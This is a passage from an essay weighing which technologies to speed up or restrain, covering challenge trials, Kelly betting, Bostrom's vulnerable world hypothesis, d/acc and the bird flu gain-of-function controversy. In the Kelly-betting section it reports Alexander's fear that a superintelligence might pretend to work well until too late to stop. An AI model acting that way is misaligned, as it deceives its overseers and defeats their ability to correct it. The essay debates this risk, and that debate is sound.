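Mowshowitz chose a more obscure law, the Jones Act, for his group's first campaign. The roughly century-old act bars foreign-built, foreign-owned or foreign-operated ships from carrying goods between American ports. In *Balsa Update and General Thank You* (2023), he said he was looking for reforms that too few people were working on. He also thought a society that had learned it could do sensible things would be better prepared for AI. *The Jones Act and the Cost of Shipping Between U.S. Ports* (Bergstresser and Melitz, 2026) describes how the Trump administration waived the act for 60 days in 2026, during a spike in oil prices, so that fuel and fertilizer could reach American ports more easily. Presidents had waived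 it several times before. The law's cost is easier to notice in an emergency than in an ordinary year, when it adds a little to the price of many things.

### Human challenge trials

To test whether a vaccine works, researchers normally give it to thousands of people, give a placebo to thousands more, and wait for some of them to catch the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in the main trial of their Covid vaccine, which began in July 2020. In the placebo group, 162 people had fallen ill with Covid by November, against 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases. The trial needed so many people because fewer than one in a hundred people in the placebo group fell ill while researchers were counting cases.

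In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate some volunteers, leave others unvaccinated, and expose all of them to the pathogen under medical supervision, so they don't have to wait for chance infections. If half of unprotected volunteers become infected and the vaccine prevents 95% of infections, researchers with fifty people in each group would expect about 25 infections among the unvaccinated and one or two among the vaccinated. They could see that difference within weeks.

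American regulators have accepted this kind of evidence. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vaxchora, a cholera vaccine for travellers, after a challenge trial in which it prevented about 90% of serious cases among volunteers exposed to cholera ten days after vaccination. The claim in *Muddling Along* that regulation has almost eliminated challenge trials is therefore somewhat exaggerated, at least for diseases that doctors can reliably treat.

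Covid was a harder case, because at first doctors had no reliable cure. British researchers ran a challenge study in which they put a small dose of the virus into the noses of 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. But the first volunteers received the virus in March 2021, three months after Britain began vaccinating the public, because the researchers needed time to get ethical approval, produce a pure supply of the virus and settle on a safe dose.

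A challenge trial also can't answer every question. Young volunteers who catch a mild infection tell researchers little about whether a vaccine keeps eighty-year-olds out of hospital. A side effect that affects one person in 5,000 would probably not appear among fifty vaccinated volunteers, but researchers could expect about four cases among 20,000. For this reason the FDA wanted about two months of safety data on thousands of people before it would authorise a Covid vaccine. A challenge trial can show sooner whether a vaccine works, but it doesn't replace the collection of safety data.

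### What a month of delay costs

The argument for taking risks to save time depends on how many people die in the meantime. Watson and colleagues (2022), in a modelling study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, estimated that Covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. When they used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) to allow for Covid deaths that nobody had recorded, their estimate rose to 19.8 million. Dividing by twelve gives 1.2 to 1.65 million deaths prevented per month. The simplest estimate of what an earlier vaccine would have achieved is then

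lives saved = deaths prevented per month × months gained.

One month gained would have saved 1.2 to 1.65 million people, and three months would have saved 3.6 to about 5 million.

These numbers are almost certainly too high for the first months. Factories had made a limited number of doses by December 2020, and approving a vaccine in November would not have produced the doses that became available the following summer. If only a tenth as many people could have been vaccinated, the same arithmetic gives 120,000 to 165,000 lives per month. That may be too low, because governments gave the first doses to the old and to medical staff, and a dose given to an old person prevented more deaths than one given to a student.

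Watson and colleagues' lower figure has a statistical range of 13.7 to 15.9 million, but the choice of how to count deaths changes the estimate by more than that. The estimate also depends on an assumption about what people would have done without vaccines. If governments had kept schools and workplaces closed for longer, fewer people would have died of Covid, but the closures would have done serious harm in other ways.

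Saving even 100,000 lives would be an enormous benefit compared with the danger to a few hundred healthy young volunteers. But the number of months gained is doubtful, because a challenge trial could have brought Covid vaccines forward by a month or two only if researchers had begun preparing it in the spring of 2020 and the safety data had been ready in time. The advocates' case is therefore better as an argument for preparing challenge trials before the next pandemic than as a claim about how many people regulators killed in the last one. The calculation also assumes that the vaccine works well. Russia and China approved their first Covid vaccines before Western countries did, and *Muddling Along* notes that those vaccines were less effective.

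### Longer lives and enhanced minds

Most advocates want medicine to slow ageing as well as cure particular diseases. An eighty-five-year-old cured of cancer may die of heart disease or dementia a few years later, because old age makes all three more likely. Slowing ageing could delay many diseases at once, but no trial has yet shown that a drug can do this in people. Trials are difficult because people age slowly, and because regulators approve drugs for specific diseases and don't count ageing as one.

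Buterin hopes that some of the answers will come from research on infections. Viruses that remain in the body after an illness may contribute to long Covid, and there are signs that they also contribute to Alzheimer's disease. If so, he writes, dealing with them throughout the body may be key to solving ageing. This is a guess that depends on another guess, but research on persistent viruses would be useful even if it did nothing for ageing. Cryonics is more of a gamble, since nobody has yet revived a frozen person.

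A common objection to anti-ageing treatments is that only the rich would benefit. Buterin quotes Tuljapurkar, a researcher who predicted that wealthy countries would get them and that the rest of the world could become a permanent underclass. Buterin, however, expects the price to fall quickly. The objection also seems too strong, since it would apply to almost every expensive new medicine.

A further reason some advocates want to enhance human intelligence is to have smarter people before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky doubts that today's researchers can make a superintelligence safe, or even tell a good plan for doing so from a bad one. People with much greater ability might manage it. On this view, the time gained by halting work on superintelligence could be used for enhancement.

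Embryo selection is the method closest to practice. When parents use in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory can estimate from their embryos' DNA how the embryos compare on some trait. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points if scientists could read the relevant genes almost perfectly. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that the genetic knowledge of their time would allow a gain of only about 2.5 points, with a wide range around it. The gain grows slowly with the number of embryos, so producing more of them is a poor substitute for better genetic knowledge.

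Even the larger gain would come late, because a child born in 2027 could hardly begin serious research before the late 2040s. Yudkowsky's plan therefore needs either a very long halt to superintelligence development or a way to enhance adults, which nobody has. Enhanced people might also use their abilities to build superintelligence sooner, so the halt would have to start before they were enhanced and remain in place afterward.

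Buterin wants enhancement for a different reason. He hopes that brain-computer interfaces will link people and AI increasingly closely, until superintelligence is a combination of the two rather than a separate machine that people must try to control. In a passage that *Muddling Along* quotes, Alexander says genetic enhancement is the only technology he knows of, besides AI, that could rescue a stagnating civilisation. He expects governments to be even more willing to ban it than AI.

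Enhancement could also waste effort. Buterin gives the example of plastic surgery. If everyone has it, people spend money and risk their health to look better than their neighbours, then get used to the new standard, and nobody ends up much better off. He thinks some biotechnology could have the same effect on a larger scale. This worry seems to apply less to intelligence than to beauty, because a clever person's discoveries help others. But parents who enhance their children to win university places would still be competing for a fixed number of them.

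### Harms that nobody records

Advocates explain the delays in all these fields in much the same way. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, journalists can find the victims and Congress can summon the official responsible. If the regulator delays a good drug, the people who die were already ill, and their families may never learn that a treatment was awaiting approval. An official who wants to keep her job therefore has good reason to ask for another study. In his reply to Andreessen, Buterin complained that bioethicists treat twenty deaths in an experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic.

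Alexander applies this to the boards that review the ethics of medical research. He writes that fear of a handful of deaths from unethical science has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by delaying good research. He gives no calculation for that number in the essay, so it is better evidence of what he believes than of how large the harm is. The harm from coal smoke is better documented, since researchers have at least estimated how many people it kills.

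Thalidomide is the best-known case on the other side. This sedative was already popular in Europe, where doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, when an American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, thought the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. By the usual estimate it harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples.

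Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first refused it. She was worried about poor data and, later, about reports of nerve damage. She could refuse it because new drugs had to be shown to be safe, and this general requirement protected people from a danger that nobody had foreseen. The case is awkward for anyone who would speed up everything except a short list of known dangers, because nobody in 1960 would have put a sedative on that list.

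Alexander counts thalidomide among technology's real losses, along with leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but argues that society mostly recovered and that a world which tries new medicines is far better than one which doesn't. That is true, but Kelsey made one company wait without stopping anyone from trying new medicines, and the wait did patients little harm because they could take other sedatives. Waiting for a vaccine during a pandemic does far more harm. A regulator who took the harms of delay seriously could have refused thalidomide in 1960 and still allowed challenge trials in 2020.

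Kelsey also worked under an older, lighter law that required companies to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. Congress added the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide scandal. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the change had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better, though other economists have disputed his analysis. Thalidomide is good evidence for the safety review that existed in 1960, but people who defend the later requirements need other examples.

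## What test separates the exceptions from the rest?

People who want to stop one technology have to explain why they aren't making the mistake that others made about nuclear power. Aaronson raises this challenge in *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post he wrote while working on making OpenAI's products safer. He says he constantly thinks about the activists and intellectuals who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They wanted to protect the world from nuclear weapons, meltdowns and radioactive waste, and he has never read of one who had doubts. He argues that they made reactors so slow and expensive to build that people burned more fossil fuels instead, which helped cause today's climate change.

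A rough calculation shows how much harm such a mistake can do. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At the lower of the Our World in Data death rates given earlier, a coal plant with the same output kills nearly 200 people a year, while the reactor kills about one every four years.

Aaronson probably blames the activists too much, since regulation explains only part of why American reactors became more expensive. One of his readers pointed out that many activists at the time expected fossil fuels to run out soon. But the analogy doesn't depend on how much blame they deserve. Intelligent people were certain that a frightening technology had to be stopped, and they were wrong about which choice was more dangerous.

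Aaronson added that the activists might yet turn out to have saved civilisation, if global warming proved to be the only thing preventing a new ice age. He took the story as a reason not to accept anyone's detailed forecast about AI, whether it ends in utopia or extinction.

Scott Alexander replied that he and Aaronson didn't really disagree, because he read Aaronson as arguing mainly against people who would ban AI for spreading misinformation or upsetting its users. But Alexander agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power and also fears superintelligence, so he still had to explain how the two technologies differ. A good answer would be a test that someone could have applied to reactors in 1975, without knowing how nuclear power would turn out.

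### Who bears the risk

Yudkowsky and Soares look at who might be harmed. In *Are you anti-technology?*, they distinguish between gambling with your own life, your customers' lives, the lives of innocent bystanders and the survival of the human species. They think the last gamble is even worse when the field is immature and the odds are awful.

These advocates are relaxed about risks to customers because customers can consent to them. A volunteer in a challenge trial can refuse to take part, and a passenger who distrusts an airline can take the train. Customers' fears also make products safer. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which never really recovered commercially from a series of early crashes. Other manufacturers quickly learned from the crashes to build much safer aircraft. He calls this a safety loop, and says it works best when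 a danger is obvious and falls immediately on the customer.

The loop works much less well when the harm falls on other people, or is slow or hard to measure. Early refrigerators, for example, used ammonia, which is poisonous, until manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer to have in a kitchen. The new refrigerants then damaged the ozone layer, which protects everyone. A family whose refrigerator worked well had no reason to complain to the manufacturer, so governments had to deal with the problem through international agreements.

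Consent can't be the whole test, though. Yudkowsky and Soares approve of London's coal burning even though the people who breathed the smoke never agreed to it. Aaronson, defending AI companies, asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power, cars and radio on the public. If everyone affected had to agree first, hardly any important technology would be allowed.

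Yudkowsky and Soares therefore rely mostly on scope, meaning how many people could be harmed. The best reason to treat extinction differently from harm to a very large number of bystanders is that survivors can compensate victims, change the law or give up the technology. Extinction would leave nobody to do these things, and everyone who might have lived later would be lost too.

This also shows the limits of a rule that Aaronson suggested for the chatbots of early 2023. About 100 million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and he knew of no deaths from it. He asked whether curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until the harm reached at least 0.001% of what society accepts from cars, power saws and toasters. That rule is sensible for toasters, because a single fire does limited damage, but waiting for harm is a bad plan when the first serious case might destroy the world.

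In 1975, the scope test would have been fairly easy to apply to accidents at nuclear plants. A meltdown can poison a region, but there is no known way for it to kill everyone. Even if Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people, that is about one in 80,000 of the people alive in 1986. The test would have been harder to apply to nuclear weapons, because an opponent of nuclear power could reasonably have argued that more reactors would help more countries build bombs, and that a nuclear war would endanger people everywhere.

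So it helps to ask whether anyone can set an upper limit on the harm. Engineers can set a rough one for a reactor or a cargo ship. Alexander claims that all technologies other than AI fail in "predictable and limited ways", but one of his readers replied that carbon dioxide once seemed about as harmless as water vapour. The coal example supports the reader. People who burned coal in Victorian London could see that it dirtied their city, but few knew that it also warmed the planet. They would have put coal in the wrong category because they didn't know who the bystanders were.

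Gain-of-function research is also hard to classify under this test. A pandemic can reach every country, and its victims haven't agreed to the experiment that caused it. But if a virus killed 2% of the world's people, humanity would survive and could learn from the disaster. To include gain-of-function research, someone who makes exceptions only for threats to the whole species would have to show that an engineered virus could be far worse than that, or else lower their threshold.

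### Betting everything at once

Alexander's main argument comes from gambling. Kelly betting means staking the share of your wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. In his example, a slightly psychic gambler starts with $1,000 and bets on coin flips. If she guesses right, she wins as much as she staked, and she guesses right 75% of the time. For a bet at these even odds, the formula is

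best share to stake = chance of winning − chance of losing = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

She should therefore stake half her money each time. To see why, suppose she plays four times with typical luck, winning three times and losing once. Each win multiplies her money by 1 plus the share she stakes, and the loss multiplies it by 1 minus that share.

| Share staked each time | What $1,000 becomes after three wins and a loss |
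|---|---|
| 10% | $1,198 |
| 50% | $1,688 |
| 90% | $686 |
| 100% | $0 |

Staking too little wastes a good opportunity. But if she stakes 90%, she ends up poorer with typical luck, even though every bet is in her favour.

This danger doesn't show up in averages. If she stakes everything five times, her average result is about $7,600, but she has a 76% chance of ending with nothing, because she keeps her money only if she wins all five times (0.75^5, or about 24%). If she stakes half of what she has each time, her average result is only about $3,050, but she never loses everything and has a 63% chance of finishing with more than $2,500.

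Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society should take nearly all of them. Most put only part of what we have at risk, and the gains from the successes easily outweigh the losses from the failures. He compares pursuing a technology that could destroy the world to staking 100% of what we have. He imagines ten technologies like AI, each with an even chance of going well or killing everyone. Humanity would have a 1 in 1,024 chance (0.5^10) of surviving all ten.

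That result depends almost entirely on the 50% he put in. The same calculation with other numbers gives very different answers.

| Chance that each technology destroys humanity | Chance of surviving one | Chance of surviving ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 2% | 98% | 82% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% |

Someone who believes the top row should oppose such technologies, while someone who believes the bottom row might decide that the benefits are worth the risk, although a 1% chance of extinction is still alarming. The betting argument explains why extinction is a special kind of loss, but it can't show that AI is likely to cause it. Several of Alexander's readers made this complaint, and one suggested that opponents of nuclear power probably thought its odds were as bad as Alexander thinks AI's are.

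Aaronson's numbers are near the middle of the table. In *Should GPT exist?* he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest risk of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. If extinction means losing everything humanity has to look forward to, accepting a 2% risk makes sense only if he thinks the answers would make that future at least about 2% better.

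Some people mistook Aaronson's 2% for his estimate of the danger. In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he did estimate the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and also put it at around 2%. He thought the chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity was about the same or even higher. He therefore favoured going ahead with AI research, but "with extreme caution". A reader of his earlier post had told him that the risk couldn't reasonably be below about 30%. With these estimates, the two of them could accept every step of Alexander's argument and still disagree about what to do.

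A more technical objection concerns how much an extra gain is worth. The Kelly formula gives the best bet for someone with logarithmic utility, who values each doubling of wealth equally, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. Someone who values every extra dollar equally maximizes expected value by staking everything on every flip, despite almost certainly ending up with nothing. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that, regardless of utility, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer over enough rounds than someone who stakes any other fixed share. But a person might care about more than being richer in most cases.

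Neither assumption works well for the survival of humanity. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so strict logarithmic utility would forbid any risk of losing everything, however small. But Alexander obviously thinks people were right to try the first vaccination, which he says had perhaps a one in 100 billion chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone. If we instead value gains in proportion to their size, and success with AI would make the future 100 times better, we should accept up to a 99% chance of extinction. Most people would reject both conclusions, so we can't use a formula from gambling to decide how much risk to accept.

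Other readers questioned whether pursuing AI means staking everything. One argued that AI research consists of many projects, such as the chess program Stockfish and the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that each was a small bet. On this view, the Kelly approach is to do some research, then do more if the results are good. This is a strong objection if people can see when something has started to go wrong. But Alexander fears that a badly designed superintelligence would pretend to work well until it was too late to stop it. In that case, good results wouldn't show that the next step was safe.

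### A technology that destroys its inventors

The effects of a technology depend partly on who can use it, so the gambling argument is incomplete when it treats a technology as one bet that humanity either wins or loses. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than care.

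Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, physicists would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. The government would then have had to confiscate glass and batteries, search homes and watch everyone closely. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, but he still expects that many cities would have been destroyed, some by people who just wanted to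 see what would happen.

His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Under this hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way of solving global problems when vital national interests are involved, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

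He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now more than a billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is lower than extinction, so an engineered pandemic could meet it without killing everyone. That solves part of the problem that gain-of-function research poses for the scope test.

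Bostrom also argues that the more destructive each attack is, the fewer people need access to a technology before it could devastate civilisation. A few would be enough if a single attack would kill hundreds of millions, but it would take many more if each attack destroyed only a city. On this measure, a nuclear reactor is fairly safe, since building one takes a large organisation and years of work. A pathogen is much more worrying if someone in an ordinary laboratory could make it from published instructions.

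Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, humanity isn't necessarily doomed. His remedies are hard to accept, because general protection against technologies that make mass destruction easy would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. For biology, he mentions narrower measures, such as background checks for some laboratory workers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

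### Defence and d/acc

Selective accelerationists who dislike surveillance hope that better defences will prevent disaster without it. Bostrom allows that a period of danger can end if a new technology makes protection affordable. The hope for better defences is very old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China during the Warring States period. They aimed to make aggressive war impractical, so they tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, taught defensive warfare and helped cities under attack.

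Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, sort technologies by their effect on a particular risk. Society might delay or halt those that increase the risk, and should prefer to advance those that reduce it. They divide the risk-reducing technologies into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. For coal smoke, for example, a mask is defensive, a filter on the chimney is a safety technology, and a wind turbine that makes coal unnecessary is a substitute. They themselves use low-emission energy as an example of how the timing of inventions can reduce harm.

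People who want most technology to advance faster care a great deal about whether a dangerous technology has a safer substitute. If a substitute offers the same benefit, the world loses very little by stopping the dangerous technology. For instance, a virologist who could learn as much from a harmless virus would have little reason to work with a dangerous one. If no substitute exists, slowing the technology means giving up its benefits, at least for a time.

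The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives, and the authors concluded that both are sometimes possible. In the 2022 version, they described it as one way of generating ideas, which policymakers should then consider more broadly. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the version published in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, gave the approach a new name.

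Buterin's d/acc adds a political aim to this. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the four meanings of the "d" from the original essay: defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. "Differential" and "defence" together mean that defensive technologies should advance faster than others. The other two reflect Buterin's distrust of plans that give a few gatekeepers extreme power.

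He thinks defence and freedom support each other, because people who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful ruler. His main example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade. He believes this helped it keep an unusually free and decentralised government.

Buterin's experience funding software projects gave him another reason to prefer defence. He advised Gitcoin Grants, a programme in which many small donors influence how a larger fund is shared out. In one round, some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom many participants thought harmful. Buterin proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's grant, and lots of participants hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority are much better at supporting good things than at punishing bad ones. Building a defence avoids some of this trouble because people don't have to agree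 first on who the villains are.

Nielsen thinks d/acc doesn't solve the problem of who pays for the defences. Safety often benefits people who haven't paid for it, so markets provide too little. He notes that the makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and suggests that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He worries more about what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person cause a catastrophe. If such recipes exist and no defence works against them, the only protection is not to discover them. He thinks d/acc is a good start but has no answer to that problem.

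### Can anyone tell in advance?

A test based on offence and defence is useful only if people can agree which side each technology favours. In his essay, Buterin classified nuclear weapons as favouring attackers, and nuclear power as neutral and good for human flourishing. He admitted that some technologies could fall on both sides.

Nielsen has found that well-informed people disagree completely about whether a given technology is defensive or offensive, while each insists the answer is obvious. He thinks this is a major problem. For example, some say brain-computer interfaces are defensive because they could help humans keep up with superintelligent AI. Others say they are offensive because a company or government might use them to influence what people think.

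His military examples are also hard to classify. In the 1980s, President Reagan proposed a shield to protect the United States against long-range missiles. Many analysts feared that this seemingly defensive system would make the country more willing to attack first, because it would have less reason to fear retaliation. A nuclear force that can survive an attack and strike back is equally ambiguous, since it can destroy another country but exists to discourage anyone from starting a war.

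Even vaccines aren't completely defensive. A government could vaccinate its own soldiers and then release the disease, or deny the vaccine to its enemies. These possible uses don't make vaccines mainly a weapon. Nielsen still thinks vaccines clearly reduce danger overall, so they are a weak example of the problem.

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, is a better example. Some people hope to cool the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, while others fear that this would disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply of a large part of humanity. Nielsen says Bostrom treats geoengineering as obviously offensive, but the passage Nielsen quotes warns only against forms that would let "random individuals" make drastic changes to the climate on their own. This narrower warning is much easier to accept, which suggests that some disagreements come from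 overly broad categories.

Nielsen thinks classification is often reasonably clear for technologies that already exist, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. The long-term effects of something new are much harder to predict. He recommends that people who fund defensive technology check their judgements regularly and ask for independent opinions from many sources.

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay that also gives some reason to doubt any such test. The essay is by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb. He thought useful and harmful techniques were so close together that nobody could ever "separate the lions from the lambs", and that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong. In his view, safety could come only from a long series of small, correct decisions.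 If he was right, a list of exceptions is at best a temporary judgement that people must keep revising.

People can also fail to notice a danger that is very close. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks this was less foolish than it now sounds. Without a deep knowledge of physics, someone who had never heard of nuclear weapons would think it impossible to destroy a city by bringing together two pieces of metal, each small enough for one person to carry.

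A short list of exceptions could leave out a danger that nobody foresees, as it would have left out thalidomide. A technology like Bostrom's easy bomb might come from a field that nobody is worried about, and faster progress in general would bring the discovery sooner. Selective accelerationists can reasonably reply that slowing all of science would also delay cures and defences, but this means accepting some risk from technologies that aren't on the list.

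### Is "technology" a useful category?

The argument with Aaronson is partly about AI's reference class, the group of similar past cases that people use to estimate what will happen with it. The record is encouraging if AI belongs with electricity and vaccines, but much worse if it belongs with biological weapons.

Holly Elmore considers "technology" too broad a category to judge as a whole. She calls using it that way a "bucket error", a term for treating separate ideas as if they were one. In the original example, a little girl thought that being a writer and spelling correctly were the same thing, so when someone pointed out a misspelled word, she cried that she could too be a writer. Elmore believes people make the same mistake when they treat a claim that one technology is dangerous as an attack on all of them.

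Her examples of technology include controlled fire, the plough, computer viruses, glucose monitors and a butterfly hair clip. These have so little in common that we can't infer much about superintelligence from their average record. She also accuses enthusiasts of citing vaccines and electricity but leaving out inconvenient cases such as chemical weapons, which governments have restricted without holding the world back.

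Choosing another class doesn't settle the matter, though, because people can draw opposite conclusions from almost the same comparison. Elmore says one could just as accurately call advanced AI an "alien mind", and takes this as a reason for fear. Aaronson also calls GPT an alien, but he is eager to learn from it and says people should "hold our fire" because it hasn't attacked anyone.

The reader who refused to call AI an exception, despite his fears about it, defended "technology is good" as a default. He compared it with the rule that lying is bad. Most people accept that rule but think a lie is sometimes right, and having the rule helps them remember to ask for strong evidence before making an exception. He also thought many people are biased against new technology while happily using what was new ten years ago, so a default in favour of technology would help correct that bias.

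A second reader replied with an example that separates two questions: whether AI will probably turn out well, and whether its risks are acceptable. If AI had a 90% chance of leading to an amazing future and a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, it would fit the rule that technology usually turns out well, but it might still be far too dangerous to build. Much of the dispute over whether AI is an "exception" disappears once people say which question they mean.

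A third reader argued for the broadest possible class, technology as a whole. He said that nobody has built the kind of AI that people fear, so nobody has the evidence to put it in a narrower class, and that technology's overall record is good. If 100 technologies have appeared and none has destroyed civilisation, a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for such cases gives a 1 in 102 chance, or about 1%, that the next one will. With 1,000 technologies, the chance is about 0.1%. A clean record makes a high risk less likely, but it can't prove that the risk is zero.

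The answer also depends on how we count technologies. If every hair clip counts as a separate technology, we can make the risk look as small as we like, even though hair clips are no evidence about superintelligence. Another problem, which Elmore points out, is that people can only look back on a world that survived, so they would find a clean record even if survival had been unlikely.

Alexander chose an easy case to show that people may look past technology's general record. If Osama bin Laden opened a laboratory to make a supervirus, he could argue that fear of progress has killed far more people than progress has, but nobody would have to study the history of technology before stopping him. Alexander admitted that opponents of every technology may have some story about why the one they oppose is a special case, so he went on to the argument about betting. The evidence about what bin Laden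 wants is overwhelming, whereas the case against superintelligence rests on arguments about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Two people can therefore share the same default in favour of technology and still disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough to override it.

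## Why is gain-of-function research an exception?

Gain-of-function research is harder to judge than a terrorist's bioweapons laboratory, because the virologists who make pathogens more transmissible usually want to prevent pandemics, and public agencies fund much of their work. Their best-known critics are also specialists in public health. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) wrote that they strongly support research on dangerous microbes and that almost all of it carries little or no risk of starting an epidemic. Their exception was experiments meant to create "potential pandemic pathogens", new microbes that would probably make people seriously ill and spread easily between them. If, as they wrote, these experiments are a tiny part of infectious disease research, a government could stop them and still fund nearly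 all of virology.

Critics fear that an infected worker could carry a new pathogen out of the lab, or that someone could use the published results to recreate it. They might accept these dangers if the research were saving many lives, but they doubt that it is.

### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu that occasionally infects people. In the 2000s about 60% of patients with confirmed infections died, but the virus rarely spread from one person to another. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, researchers worried that the virus might evolve to spread more easily while remaining as deadly. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin looked for genetic markers of spread between mammals, so that health agencies could watch for them in wild viruses. In doing so, both teams made viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets,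 which virologists consider the best animal model of human influenza.

Fouchier announced his result at an influenza conference in 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the experiment "stupid", the result "very bad news", and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Alarming headlines followed, and then his plan to publish the details became known.

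Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, to review both. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding a publicly funded result at that stage because it might be misused. The board nevertheless recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes the board's chair, Paul Keim, as saying that anthrax was not scary at all compared with Fouchier's virus.

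In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They defended their work but wanted to give people time to discuss it. They extended the pause and ended it after about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Meanwhile the board approved revised versions of both papers, and the journals published them in full in 2012.

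By then Fouchier was describing his virus in milder terms. He said it spread between ferrets less readily than seasonal flu and had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) recalled in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, said the original paper had led the board to believe that airborne infection was also lethal. So the board first asked for secrecy partly because it had misunderstood how dangerous the virus was. But this doesn't show that the experiment was safe to attempt, because the researchers couldn't have known beforehand how the virus would behave.

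### Accidents and misuse

Laboratories have released dangerous pathogens before. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in the late 1970s, and three SARS outbreaks that began in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. These accidents killed few people, but SARS spreads less easily than influenza, and health officials could usually find and isolate patients before they infected many others.

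An influenza epidemic that began in 1977 may be a more worrying precedent. Some researchers think it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, because the virus closely resembled strains that had disappeared about twenty years earlier. Fouchier replies in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories then had few of today's safeguards.

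Better equipment can't prevent every kind of accident. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff took dangerous material out of high-security laboratories because they thought it was harmless. They thought they had killed the anthrax bacteria in one case and the Ebola virus in another, and in the third they did not know that a flu sample contained deadly bird flu. The people who then handled the samples did not know they needed to protect themselves.

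Misuse is harder to estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention that outsiders could steal a virus, someone who works in the laboratory could release it, or another scientist could recreate it from a published paper. They think each is very unlikely for any one laboratory, but point out that scientists have used pathogens from their own laboratories to cause harm. Even if a laboratory destroys a virus that turns out to be too dangerous, it can't recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded.

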